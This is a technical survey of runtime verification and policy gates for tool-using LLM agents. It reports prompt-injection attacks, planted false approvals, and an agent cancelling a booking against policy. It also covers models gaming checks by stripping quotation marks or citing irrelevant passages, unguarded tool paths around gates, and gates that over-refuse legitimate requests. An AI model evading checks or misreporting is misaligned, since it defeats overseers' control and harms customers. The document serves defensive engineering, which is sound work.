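The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The compiler flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of the requests to a tool. The same condition applied to a tool for resuming a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The developer should therefore remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the phone-line tool.

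No airline or retail pair reached 90%. The highest rate was for the rule requiring confirmation before booking a flight, which would have blocked 5 of 6 calls. Most refusals in these domains arose because the agent had made a second change without a new confirmation. If the gate had been live, the agent could have asked the customer again.

The replay needs no model and no invented test cases, but it is a coarse check. A rule that wrongly refuses a fifth of legitimate calls stays well below the threshold. A successful conversation may also contain a call that broke the policy, so some refusals are correct. The replay cannot test rules for a tool that the agent never used in a successful conversation, such as the airline's certificate tool.

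### Fewer violations and some lost work

The researchers then tested the compiled gates with gemma-4-26B, a small open model, as the agent. They counted violations using hand-written rules separate from the gates' own.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
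| Tasks solved | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks solved without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The first row counts only changes that went ahead. On the airline tasks, the gate refused 226 attempts, and the agent made about a third as many changes as before. The retail agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it, so inactivity does not explain its lower violation rate. The differences in tasks solved could be due to chance.

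The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. With the gate, they are 2.6% and 5.3%.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The compiler drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. A missing rule causes no error message, so the developer should list the clauses without rules and decide how to handle each one.

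The airline gate also refused some legitimate requests. The rule about basic economy blocked every use of the flight-change tool, including cabin upgrades that the policy allows. The hand-written rules also counted these upgrades as violations, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal the mistake.

The downside was much greater in some domains of AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each domain and compiled it into rules. Their central rule let the agent act only on targets the user had named, except that in banking it could also act on payees in the transaction history.

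| Domain | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel could be chance, but those in office work and messaging are too large to be. A messaging assistant often has to follow a link that a colleague posted, and the rule cannot distinguish that link from one an attacker posted. This kind of rule therefore suits payments better than open-ended work with messages. Despite the zero for banking, in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent made an unrequested payment to a payee already in the account's history, which the rule permits.

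### Alternatives to structural checks

Other systems use different methods to make compiled rules trustworthy. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translate the policy into logical formulas and run a solver before each tool call. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove that generated policy code satisfies a formal contract. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes the method behind ToolGuard, which compiles a policy into code that guards each tool and repairs that code until it passes generated tests. Kang and colleagues instead have a model judge each proposed change.

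| Approach | What it guarantees | Main cost | What still depends on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks (*NOMOS*) | No rule has the listed defects | 40 model calls per policy version, then microseconds per tool call | Drafting the rules |
| Solver (Winston and colleagues) | The call is consistent with the formulas, given the extracted values | Expert review, then a model call and a solver run per tool call | Drafting the formulas and extracting the values |
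| Verified code (Miculicich and colleagues) | The code satisfies its contract for every input the contract covers | A contract and proof per policy, then a model call per check | Writing the code and contract, and filling in the inputs |
| Generated tests (*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*) | The code passes the tests | Model calls to write and repair the code, none afterwards | Writing the code and test examples |
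| Judge (Kang and colleagues) | Nothing | A model call for every proposed change | Every verdict |

The solver's guarantee is weaker than it sounds if the formulas are incomplete. Winston and colleagues first asked a model to write them directly, which produced syntax errors and undefined symbols. Feeding the errors back gave valid formulas that omitted many requirements. Amazon's Automated Reasoning service covered about 95% of the policy, according to a model judge, but many of its rules were too loose. One had this form:

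within_24_hours → may_cancel

A rule written with "if" allows cancellation within 24 hours but places no restriction on older bookings. The solver permits a call whenever some assignment of the unsettled values satisfies all the formulas, so it can set `may_cancel` to true for a booking made last month. The airline's earlier solver rule avoids this because it uses "exactly when" (⇔) instead of "if".

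The researchers corrected the formulas by hand before testing them. With the solver, 29% of the agent's changes were invalid, compared with about half without it, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. GPT-4o extracted the values from the conversation, so the solver's check could still rely on a false statement made there.

Verified code has a similar gap. It is proved to satisfy a contract, which states what must be true before the code runs and what the code then ensures. For the cancellation gate, this proof does not show that the model set `flown` correctly. The model also writes the contract, so Miculicich and colleagues rely on the user to confirm that the contract matches the policy. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write the specification, the checking code and a Lean proof that the code meets the specification. The proof can still succeed if the model misread the policy when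 it wrote the specification.

Generated tests cover only the situations the model produced, and the model may make the same mistake about a clause in both the code and the tests. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, ToolGuard's gates blocked legitimate changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*NOMOS* compared its gate with its own version of Kang and colleagues' judge. The share of airline tasks solved was almost the same, 47.6% with the gate and 47.2% with the judge. The judge required 347 model calls in 250 conversations and made the conversations 74% longer on average. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which also uses a model as verifier, describes itself as "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee".

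Structural checks and replay are lightweight enough to use with any of these methods, but none of the methods establishes that a rule has the same meaning as the policy, so a person has to compare the two. This is manageable for the ten airline rules because the compiler stores each one beside its source sentence.

### Rules about past events

The *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that most real policies depend on what led to an action as well as the action itself. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, give the example of network access, which is harmless for a weather query but unsafe after the agent has read sensitive files. They wrote one policy as a logic program, as ordinary code and as instructions for a model. Given the same facts, all three versions gave the correct result in 20 scenarios. Performance fell substantially when they removed the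 rules about combinations of actions, so in this small test those rules mattered more than the notation.

Temporal logic is a compact notation for rules about history. Take the rule "no destructive action without earlier approval". More precisely, whenever the agent does something destructive to an object, somebody must already have approved that action on that object. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write it as:

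□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀*a* means "for every *a*", the arrow means "implies", and the diamond means "at some point up to now". In the airline's case, *a* is a booking and the destructive action is cancelling it. Here is the rule applied to four events:

| Event | Recorded fact | Bookings approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
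| 1. The agent looks up R5077 | None | None | Pass |
| 2. The customer agrees to cancel R5077 | approved(R5077) | R5077 | Pass |
| 3. The agent cancels R5077 | destructive(R5077) | R5077 | Pass |
| 4. The agent cancels R4821 | destructive(R4821) | R5077 | Violation |

The rule is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it by blocking the fourth event. The gate only has to track which bookings the customer has approved. If the log recorded an approval without its booking number, the approval of R5077 would also appear to cover R4821.

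In this formula an approval never expires. That matters little for cancellations, but one approval could cover any number of payments to the same person. Single-use confirmations, described earlier, prevent this, and a rule can also set a time limit. In hours, a requirement for consent within the past day before exporting an object *o* becomes:

□ ∀*o*. (export(*o*) → ◆[0,24] consent(*o*))

Kekatos and colleagues tested this rule on a log they had written themselves. The rule allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an otherwise identical one 48 hours after consent.

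### Testing history rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules on attack records that researchers already share. They wrote five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a setting. Code sorted the recorded tool calls into these kinds by keywords in the tools' names. For STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of harmless-looking calls, they used MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal formulas. No agent ran during the study, so it measures detection but not how an agent would react to a block.

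| Recorded runs | Rules fired |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough for a gate to intervene. But the rules raise too many false alarms to be used for blocking. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the flagged runs would contain one. The researchers suggest using the rules to select runs for human review.

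The high rate of false alarms comes mainly from the logs. Each AgentDojo run contains one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone. The user has no opportunity to approve a proposed action, so approved(*a*) is always false. The formula then reduces to

□ ∀*a*. ¬destructive(*a*)

or "no destructive action, ever". The other four rules collapse in the same way, and a list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts. In banking, where ordinary tasks also move money, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but fired on 79.2% of benign runs. The logs also lack timestamps, so they cannot be used to test time limits.

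Conversation records can capture approvals. In τ-bench, whose policy requires confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contained the user's permission before a change, compared with 0.6% for STAC. However, τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch.

Rules about past events helped when the logs recorded those events. For banking, the researchers replaced the approval requirement with a rule that allowed payments only to people who had appeared earlier in the account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0% and false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 benign runs, but the pattern held across many models, with 75 fewer false alarms in 700 benign banking runs.

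### Where the facts come from

A rule that requires approval fails if the model can supply the approval itself. The airline agent described earlier justified a forbidden cancellation with a colleague's verbal assurance. A gate that accepted the agent's statement as fact would have allowed the cancellation. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting a false claim of approval in a document the agent reads.

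The gate in *NOMOS* takes facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages. The researchers tested it with planted text that falsely claimed the account holder's approval. Of 144 attacks, 50 succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it, although in seven runs with the gate the agent sent an unrequested payment to a known payee.

User messages still need interpretation. One condition in the banking and travel rules checks whether the user requested a change. For some tools, it only looks for a verb such as "update" or "pay", which establishes that the user wanted some change but not which one. LeanGuard's confirmation screen avoids this ambiguity.

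Tool results can also mislead, because tools return emails and documents that outsiders wrote. If the gate accepts anything that looks like an account record, planted text can make an unknown payee appear known. Kekatos and colleagues found that this made the payee rule miss most of what it would otherwise have detected. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. The fix stopped the evasion in every test without changing the detection rate or the false alarms. It does not help if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

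To apply such a rule, the layer has to record where each value came from. The verifier from He and colleagues keeps a step counter, a log of every call with its inputs and result, and a map from each value to the tool results that contributed to it.

### What a log must record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event in a log. For the cancellation of R5077, an entry might look like this:

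```json
{"timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:42:07Z",
 "session_id": "S902",
 "actor": "agent",
 "tool": "cancel_reservation",
 "action": "cancel",
 "object": "R5077",
 "recipient": null,
 "source": "booking_lookup_17",
 "trust_domain": "booking_system",
 "approval_id": "A31",
 "state_before": "booked",
 "state_after": "cancelled"}
```

The timestamp lets a rule set time limits, and the approval ID ties the action to one confirmation. The source and trust domain show where the booking number came from. The two states let a rule depend on what an earlier call did to the booking. The program that runs the tools should write the entry, because a log written by the model would contain the model's own claims.

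The fields are easy to record, since that program has the information when it makes the call. But the approval field will stay empty if the product never gives the user a chance to approve anything. An airline that wants to enforce approval therefore has to build the confirmation step into the conversation before it writes the rule.

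## Deciding what happens when a check fails and combining several checks

A check only returns a verdict, so the developer also has to decide what the layer does after a failure. Five responses cover most cases:

| Response | When it fits | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the faulty part | Nothing else in the answer depends on it | The answer may be incomplete, and the user may not notice |
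| Correct it by code | Stored data determine the right value | None, unless the stored data are wrong |
| Regenerate the draft | The model would probably succeed on another try | A longer wait |
| Say that no answer is available | The sources lack the answer, or retries have run out | The question stays open |
| Send the case to a person | The rules require it, or a mistake would be costly | A wait for staff, possibly of hours |

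For the airline draft, the choices could be:

| Fault | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marker [7] on the seat-fee promise | Remove the clause | No supplied passage covers seat fees, and the member did not ask about them |
| "2 to 3 business days" | Correct it by code | Passage [3] contains the right words |
| Certificate for $300 | Correct it by code | The amount is 100 × 2 |
| Cancelling a part-flown trip | Block the call and send the case to a person | Passage [2] requires a transfer |

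Regenerating is not the best response to any of these faults, because code can supply the correct wording and amount, and no new draft could make the cancellation permissible. Regenerating suits a malformed record or a missing citation, which the model can often fix but code cannot.

The layer should apply the most cautious of these responses to everything that depends on the faulty part. If it applied them one by one, the draft's first sentence would still promise the blocked cancellation. Here the customer would get a fixed message saying that part of the trip has been flown and a colleague will take over. The colleague would get the draft, the list of failed checks and the corrected amount of $200.

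Users also face these disruptions when the check is wrong. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a small test in which a rule-based shield refused 2.4 calls per episode under attack and 4.6 per ordinary episode, so most of the disruption fell on users whose tasks involved no attack.

### When the check itself breaks

Suppose the cancellation gate reads a copy of the booking database, and the copy goes offline. The cancellation tool still works, but the gate can't check whether R5077 has a flown segment. A fail-open gate lets the call through, and a fail-closed gate blocks it.

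Each check needs its own setting for whether to block outputs (fail closed) or let them through (fail open) when the check itself breaks. A check on cancellations should fail closed, because the airline may be unable to restore the seats and the customer can wait or speak to a person. Failing open is defensible when a bad output would do little harm and withholding good ones would do more. For example, the assistant can still answer questions about baggage sizes if the airline's link checker breaks.

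A fail-closed layer should also keep a safe action available. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions whenever its policy checker fails, but still allows a few emergency actions authorised in advance, such as stopping or requesting human help. The airline's equivalent is the transfer to a human agent, which should work without the booking database.

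Two versions of the same system can fail differently from the same fault. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used to detect bots and pushed it over a fixed limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots by score turned away real visitors. The older version had turned an error into an ordinary-looking value, which was harder to notice than a crash and was neither failing open nor failing closed.

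After a second outage that December, Cloudflare (2025) announced that its software would log such errors and then use a known-good state or pass traffic without a score. It said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Using older data is reasonable when the data change slowly. An hour-old copy of the airline's refund policy would usually be good enough, but an hour-old booking record would not, because the flight may have left since.

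Programs often fail open without anyone choosing that behavior. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found fail-open handling in 30. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call follows a policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the check returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but they receive "allow" instead. To avoid this, code should keep "error" separate from "pass" and "fail" until a single place in the program handles it.

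Commercial products have different defaults for handling a guardrail service failure. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a guardrail that returns an error when its service is unreachable, unless the developer selects fail-open. According to TrueFoundry's *guardrails overview*, its gateway continues processing the request. Cisco's *Fail modes* lists three settings for a product that fails open by default. One setting covers an unreachable service, another covers a malformed response, and the third overrides the second. A developer who changes only one may still have a layer that fails open.

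### What retrying does to the error rate

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and a check misses 20% of the wrong drafts and rejects 5% of the good ones. On the first attempt:

- wrong drafts that pass: 0.10 × 0.20 = 2.0% of requests
- good drafts that pass: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%
- drafts withheld: 100 − 2.0 − 85.5 = 12.5%

If the layer regenerates each withheld draft, the same split applies to the new drafts. The share of requests that end in a wrong answer is then 0.020 × (1 + 0.125 + 0.125² + …), which equals 0.020/0.875, or about 2.3%.

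| Policy | Wrong answer shown | No answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 2.00% | 12.5% |
| One retry | 2.25% | 1.6% |
| Two retries | 2.28% | 0.2% |
| Retry until a draft passes | 2.29% | 0% |

Retrying produces more answers to display but does not make them more reliable. Without retries, 2.0 of every 87.5 displayed answers are wrong, the same 2.3% as with retries. With these figures, retrying is still worthwhile, since the first retry adds about 43 right answers for each wrong one.

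The calculation assumes that every new draft has the same 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier results, and that the check's error rates stay the same. But real requests differ in difficulty. In an extreme case, the model always answers 90% of requests correctly and the other 10% incorrectly, though it words each attempt differently. If the check judges each wording independently, one retry raises the share of wrong answers from 2.0% to 3.6% and adds fewer than three right answers for each additional wrong one. Retrying until a draft passes eventually shows a wrong answer for every request in that 10%.

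Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in code generation. They had models write many solutions to each programming problem, accepted the first that passed the usual tests, and used a larger set of tests to find wrong solutions among those accepted. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder and to produce more wrong solutions that passed the usual tests. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even assuming that computing was free. It could be zero for a weak model if a wrong solution did more harm than a right one did good.

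### Feedback and repeated mistakes

Telling the model why its draft failed can help it correct the fault, but it also ties the new draft to the old one. Yuvraj Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured this with Qwen coding models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 378 programming tasks. After a failure, a model received the original prompt again with one of four additions:

| Addition to the prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
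|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The figures are the shares of tasks solved within eight retries. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for models that did not see it. Seeing the failed program did less harm as the models improved, and the differences at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance. About half of the total gain came within two retries.

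More capable models may make better use of feedback. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), models tried to repair faulty configuration files for cloud servers and received a scanner's findings after each failed attempt. Claude Opus fixed 17 of 50 files on the first attempt, 28 more on the second and one more on the third. However, the paper reports no run that retried without feedback, so the later fixes may have come from retrying alone. Feedback also led Claude Sonnet to overcorrect on three files. A model told exactly what failed may also change its draft to satisfy the check without correcting the answer.

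A developer can test both kinds of retry on logged failures, and should limit either kind to one or two attempts. At the limit, a deployed layer should refuse the action or transfer the conversation. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a model reviewed the actions proposed by two small agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. To keep conversations moving, the researchers let the last proposal go ahead after three rejections in a row. This happened in 28 conversations. In each, the reviewer gave the same reason all three times, and only one of the conversations ended in success.

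### Adding a second check

Suppose the layer adds another check with the same error rates and shows a draft only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, both miss a wrong draft with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, and both pass a good one with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The wrong share of the displayed answers is then

(0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.9025) = 0.49%

or about 0.5%, down from 2.3%. The share of first drafts withheld rises from 12.5% to 18.4%, mostly because the second check adds its own false alarms. If both checks err on exactly the same drafts, the second changes nothing, and 2.3% of the displayed answers are still wrong.

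In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) measured where real checks fall between these extremes, using 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
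| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare pairs with different error rates, Yang calculates how many independent checks would miss the same share. If *P* is the share that both miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

For the two judges in the table, this gives about 1.3. Across all the pairs, with referrals to a person counted as misses, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks. The patterns and one judge together were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using a judge from another company did not clearly help.

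These results support combining code with a judge, but they do not prove that the two are independent. No attacker tried to evade the checks, and the patterns alone missed 53% of the bad actions on cloud-computing tasks. On another team's collection of risky code, pairings of patterns with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Other studies also find that judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

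*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This low overlap does not establish that the models err independently, because two judges that independently err on 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

Deterministic checks can share errors too. If the booking database records departures late, every rule that uses the departure time will make the same error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an input filter and an output filter that both cannot process Telugu written in Latin letters. A request in that form passes both filters, even if they work well in English.

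A developer should therefore judge a new check by what it would have caught that the existing checks missed, not by its accuracy alone. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern check's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

### "Zero hallucination" and the HALO architecture

Răduță and colleagues make the case for layers in their design HALO, short for Hallucination-Aware Layered Oversight. It has six:

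1. Grounded generation: the model answers from approved documents.
2. Constrained execution: a fixed workflow limits which steps and tools the model can use.
3. Verification: a judge model rates the answer, and code compares extracted values with their source.
4. Abstention: the system declines or asks a person when the scores are too low.
5. Traceability: a log records every retrieval, tool call and model call.
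6. Continuous oversight: software watches for falling quality and tests possible fixes.

The paper argues against relying on a single judge. One that catches 95% of unsupported answers still misses one in twenty, which adds up to thousands of errors a month in a busy system. A judge also tends to miss the same errors as the generator, so the paper combines safeguards with different weaknesses, as safety engineers do with unreliable parts. It uses "zero hallucination" to describe the whole system, not the model, and acknowledges that some errors will still get through.

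The reasoning is sound, and Yang's result for patterns and a judge supports it. The claim that the escape rate is the product of the layers' miss rates is much weaker. Grounding and constrained execution reduce the number of errors but do not filter answers, and traceability and oversight mostly act afterwards, so there are not six miss rates to multiply. Răduță and colleagues also write that the product bounds the escape rate, but when filters tend to miss the same errors, the true rate is higher than the product. If an answer must pass every filter, the safe upper bound is the lowest miss rate of any single filter.

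HALO's insurance figures are illustrative, so they are not evidence of how well it works in practice. In the example, a hypothetical insurer's hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%, and correctness rises from 72% to 88%, short of the example's 90% target.

Răduță and colleagues measured two parts of the design, a simplified version of the code check and a separate judge, on 2,700 responses from older models in which people had marked the hallucinations. The code check caught 84% of the hallucinated responses, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 64% of those without hallucinations. It worked best on text written from structured records. Withholding the lowest-scoring half of the responses raised the share of shown responses without hallucinations from 65.1% to 76.0%.

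They also measured how often each method ranked a hallucinated response as riskier than a good one. The code check did so 64.0% of the time, the judge 84.6%, and an average of their scores 84.1%. Averaging did not improve on the judge alone, and they suggest letting either check block a response on its own. They do not report how many hallucinations both checks missed, which is needed to test the product claim. "Zero hallucination" is therefore an aim, and a company considering such a system should ask for its measured escape rate with every filter running.

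### Order, cost and logs

When a draft must pass every check, the order affects only the cost. Suppose check A costs *a* and rejects a share *p* of drafts, while check B costs *b* and rejects a share *q*. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. A should go first when

*a*/*p* < *b*/*q*

Suppose a code check takes 3 milliseconds and rejects 5% of drafts, while a judge takes 2 seconds and rejects 10%. Then *a*/*p* is 60 milliseconds and *b*/*q* is 20 seconds, so the code check should clearly go first, although this order avoids only 5% of the judge calls.

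Larger savings come from giving the judge only the questions that code can't settle. In a preliminary run on synthetic data, *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) settled about 33% of rule evaluations by code. The result was about 5 percentage points worse than using the judge for everything, entirely because of extra flags. A layer can save still more by letting code approve some outputs outright, as in the HALLMARK cascade, but then outputs that code wrongly approves never reach the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from passing cases from a cheap model to a larger one, because both tended to err on the same cases.

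The layer should run every code check it can before it responds to a failure, since these checks take little compute. If it stopped at the bad marker in the airline draft, it might delete the clause with that marker and release the rest without checking for the forbidden cancellation.

The log should record every check's verdict, including "error" and "not run", along with the version of the rule, the data the check read and the response that followed. It should keep rejected drafts as well as the final one, so staff can see how often requests needed a retry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that such records can show whether an error came from the evidence, a tool, the agent's memory or its reasoning.

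When a model acts as a judge, the log should also record which model actually answered. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version handled 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the recorded model name was the only sign of the change.

Referrals to a person need their own category. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 bad actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The airline should count a referral as a catch only if someone reviews the action before it runs.

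## How outputs can satisfy the checks and still be wrong

A layer can run every check, log every verdict and still release a wrong answer. Most such escapes take one of four routes, which leave different symptoms and need different remedies:

| Route | Airline example | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that no check examines | The model promises to return seat fees in a sentence with no citation marker | Citations and flags fall together, or free-text fields grow longer | Have code account for every sentence and field |
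| Content that meets the rule but not its purpose | The same promise carries marker [3], a real passage about payment methods | Reviewers find errors in drafts that passed | Bring the rule closer to its purpose, or add a judge model or a person |
| An unguarded path to the same effect | The tool for changing flights can empty a booking that the gate would not let the assistant cancel | The database contains changes that the gate's log does not | Put the gate where all the paths meet, and close the rest |
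| Influence over what the check relies on | The assistant changes a booking from two passengers to three, and a $300 certificate then passes | The agent edits a record shortly before a check reads it | Keep rules, reference data and logs where the agent cannot write |

### Text that no check examines

A quotation check tests only text in quotation marks, so a false statement can pass if the marks are removed. This happened in a fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented citations and quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that an AI tool had revised the text, and he filed a corrected brief. The judge, Lori Will, wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

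One surviving sentence cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision, for a principle about the financial interests of people who manage companies. According to Will, the decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. An existence check would find the case, and a quotation check would have nothing to test. The lawyer defended the corrected brief by telling the court that its authorities were real and supported his arguments.

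When a layer reports a failed quotation and asks for a new draft, the model may just remove the quotation marks. If the airline's model did this to "2 to 3 business days", the refund time would still be wrong, but the quotation check would no longer apply. To catch this, code can store the words of each failed quotation, search the next draft for them, ignoring punctuation, and fail the draft again if they are still there. This search will miss the error if the model also rewords the sentence, so the layer should compare any number in the new sentence with the cited passage too.

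Code can sort an output's sentences into those with a citation that passed the checks, those from a fixed template, and all others. The last group will include greetings and questions as well as unsupported claims. A simple rule can withhold any sentence in that group that contains an amount, a date or a promise such as "we will", and a judge model can review the rest.

The checks can also miss text outside the main reply. A refund record may have an explanation field that the customer sees, and an email tool takes the whole message as an argument. If the layer examines only the chat window, the model can send the customer an unchecked promise by email. The developer should list every place where generated text can reach a person, including link labels and file names, and run the same checks on all of them.

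### Rules that miss their purpose

A citation rule is meant to ensure that a source supports each claim, but code usually tests only that the source exists and contains the quoted words. An output can pass a proxy test like this without meeting the rule's purpose. On the planning-language benchmark reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 96.1% of the translations by GPT-4o, an older model, had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. About 71 of every 100 translations would therefore have passed a syntax check despite being wrong.

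Gates have the same weakness. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' AI agents, ties each approval to one exact action so that nobody can reuse it for another. In scripted tests, an approval stopped working once the action's target or parameters changed. But when the researchers deliberately made the policy permissive, a request to take a protected server out of service received a valid approval and went through. They conclude that "exact binding cannot repair a policy that authorizes the wrong action". The tests did not involve a model, so they show only how the mechanism handles a given request.

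When a model adds an irrelevant citation just to satisfy a check, the error is hard to see in the verification layer's own statistics because the output counts as a pass. One sign, which code can count, is that the model cites the same passage for unrelated claims. If passage [3], on payment methods, starts to appear beside statements about baggage, seats and meals, the model is probably citing it only because a citation is required.

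Sometimes the developer can make the rule better match its purpose. For example, code could require that a sentence about seat fees cite a passage containing the word "seat". This would reject marker [3], but it would still accept a passage saying that seat fees are not refundable. Checking whether the passage supports the sentence requires a judge model or a person.

### Other paths to the same effect

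When an agent can reach the same result through several tools or programs, a check on only one of them gives little protection. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests one policy at four places where software can intercept an agent's actions, including outgoing web requests and a hook inside a coding agent. It distinguishes policy bypasses, in which an action runs although the policy denies it, from unrecorded actions, in which the system runs or refuses an action without recording that decision. The distinction is useful because even a legitimate action, if unrecorded, can reveal a path that a forbidden action could take later.

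The study also found that some interception points lacked the information needed to apply certain rules. For instance, a web request or a hook call did not carry the chain of delegation, which shows who authorised whom to act. A developer who moves a gate therefore has to confirm that its inputs are available in the new place. The study does not cover the side effects of a shell command after a hook has allowed it. This matters in practice because one approved command can start a program that does many other things.

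To find unguarded paths, the airline can compare the booking database's own change history with the gate's log. Each change should match one "allow" entry. If a change has no entry, either it bypassed the gate or its record is missing from the log, and both problems need fixing. This comparison finds a path only after somebody has used it, so the developer should also check in advance which tools could produce each forbidden effect. Defining the effect in terms of the data helps, because a rule against "any change that leaves a part-flown booking without its remaining flights" covers the flight-change tool as well as `cancel_reservation`.

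### Records the agent can change

The certificate check takes the number of passengers from the booking, so it is safe only while the agent cannot change that number. Otherwise, the agent might misread the conversation, add a passenger by mistake and then calculate the certificate from the wrong number. The check would pass because it uses the same wrong number. The τ-bench policy forbids changing the number of passengers, so a gate that blocks this change also protects the certificate check.

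*Faramesh* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, keeps the trusted part of the system small. That part contains only the code that rewrites each action in a standard form, the engine that decides on it and an append-only log. It excludes the model, the agent's software and the tools. Actions are rewritten because an attacker may try to express a forbidden one in a way the rules don't recognise. The design still assumes that the tools follow the engine's decisions, and its stated aims exclude preventing a model from forming a mistaken intention.

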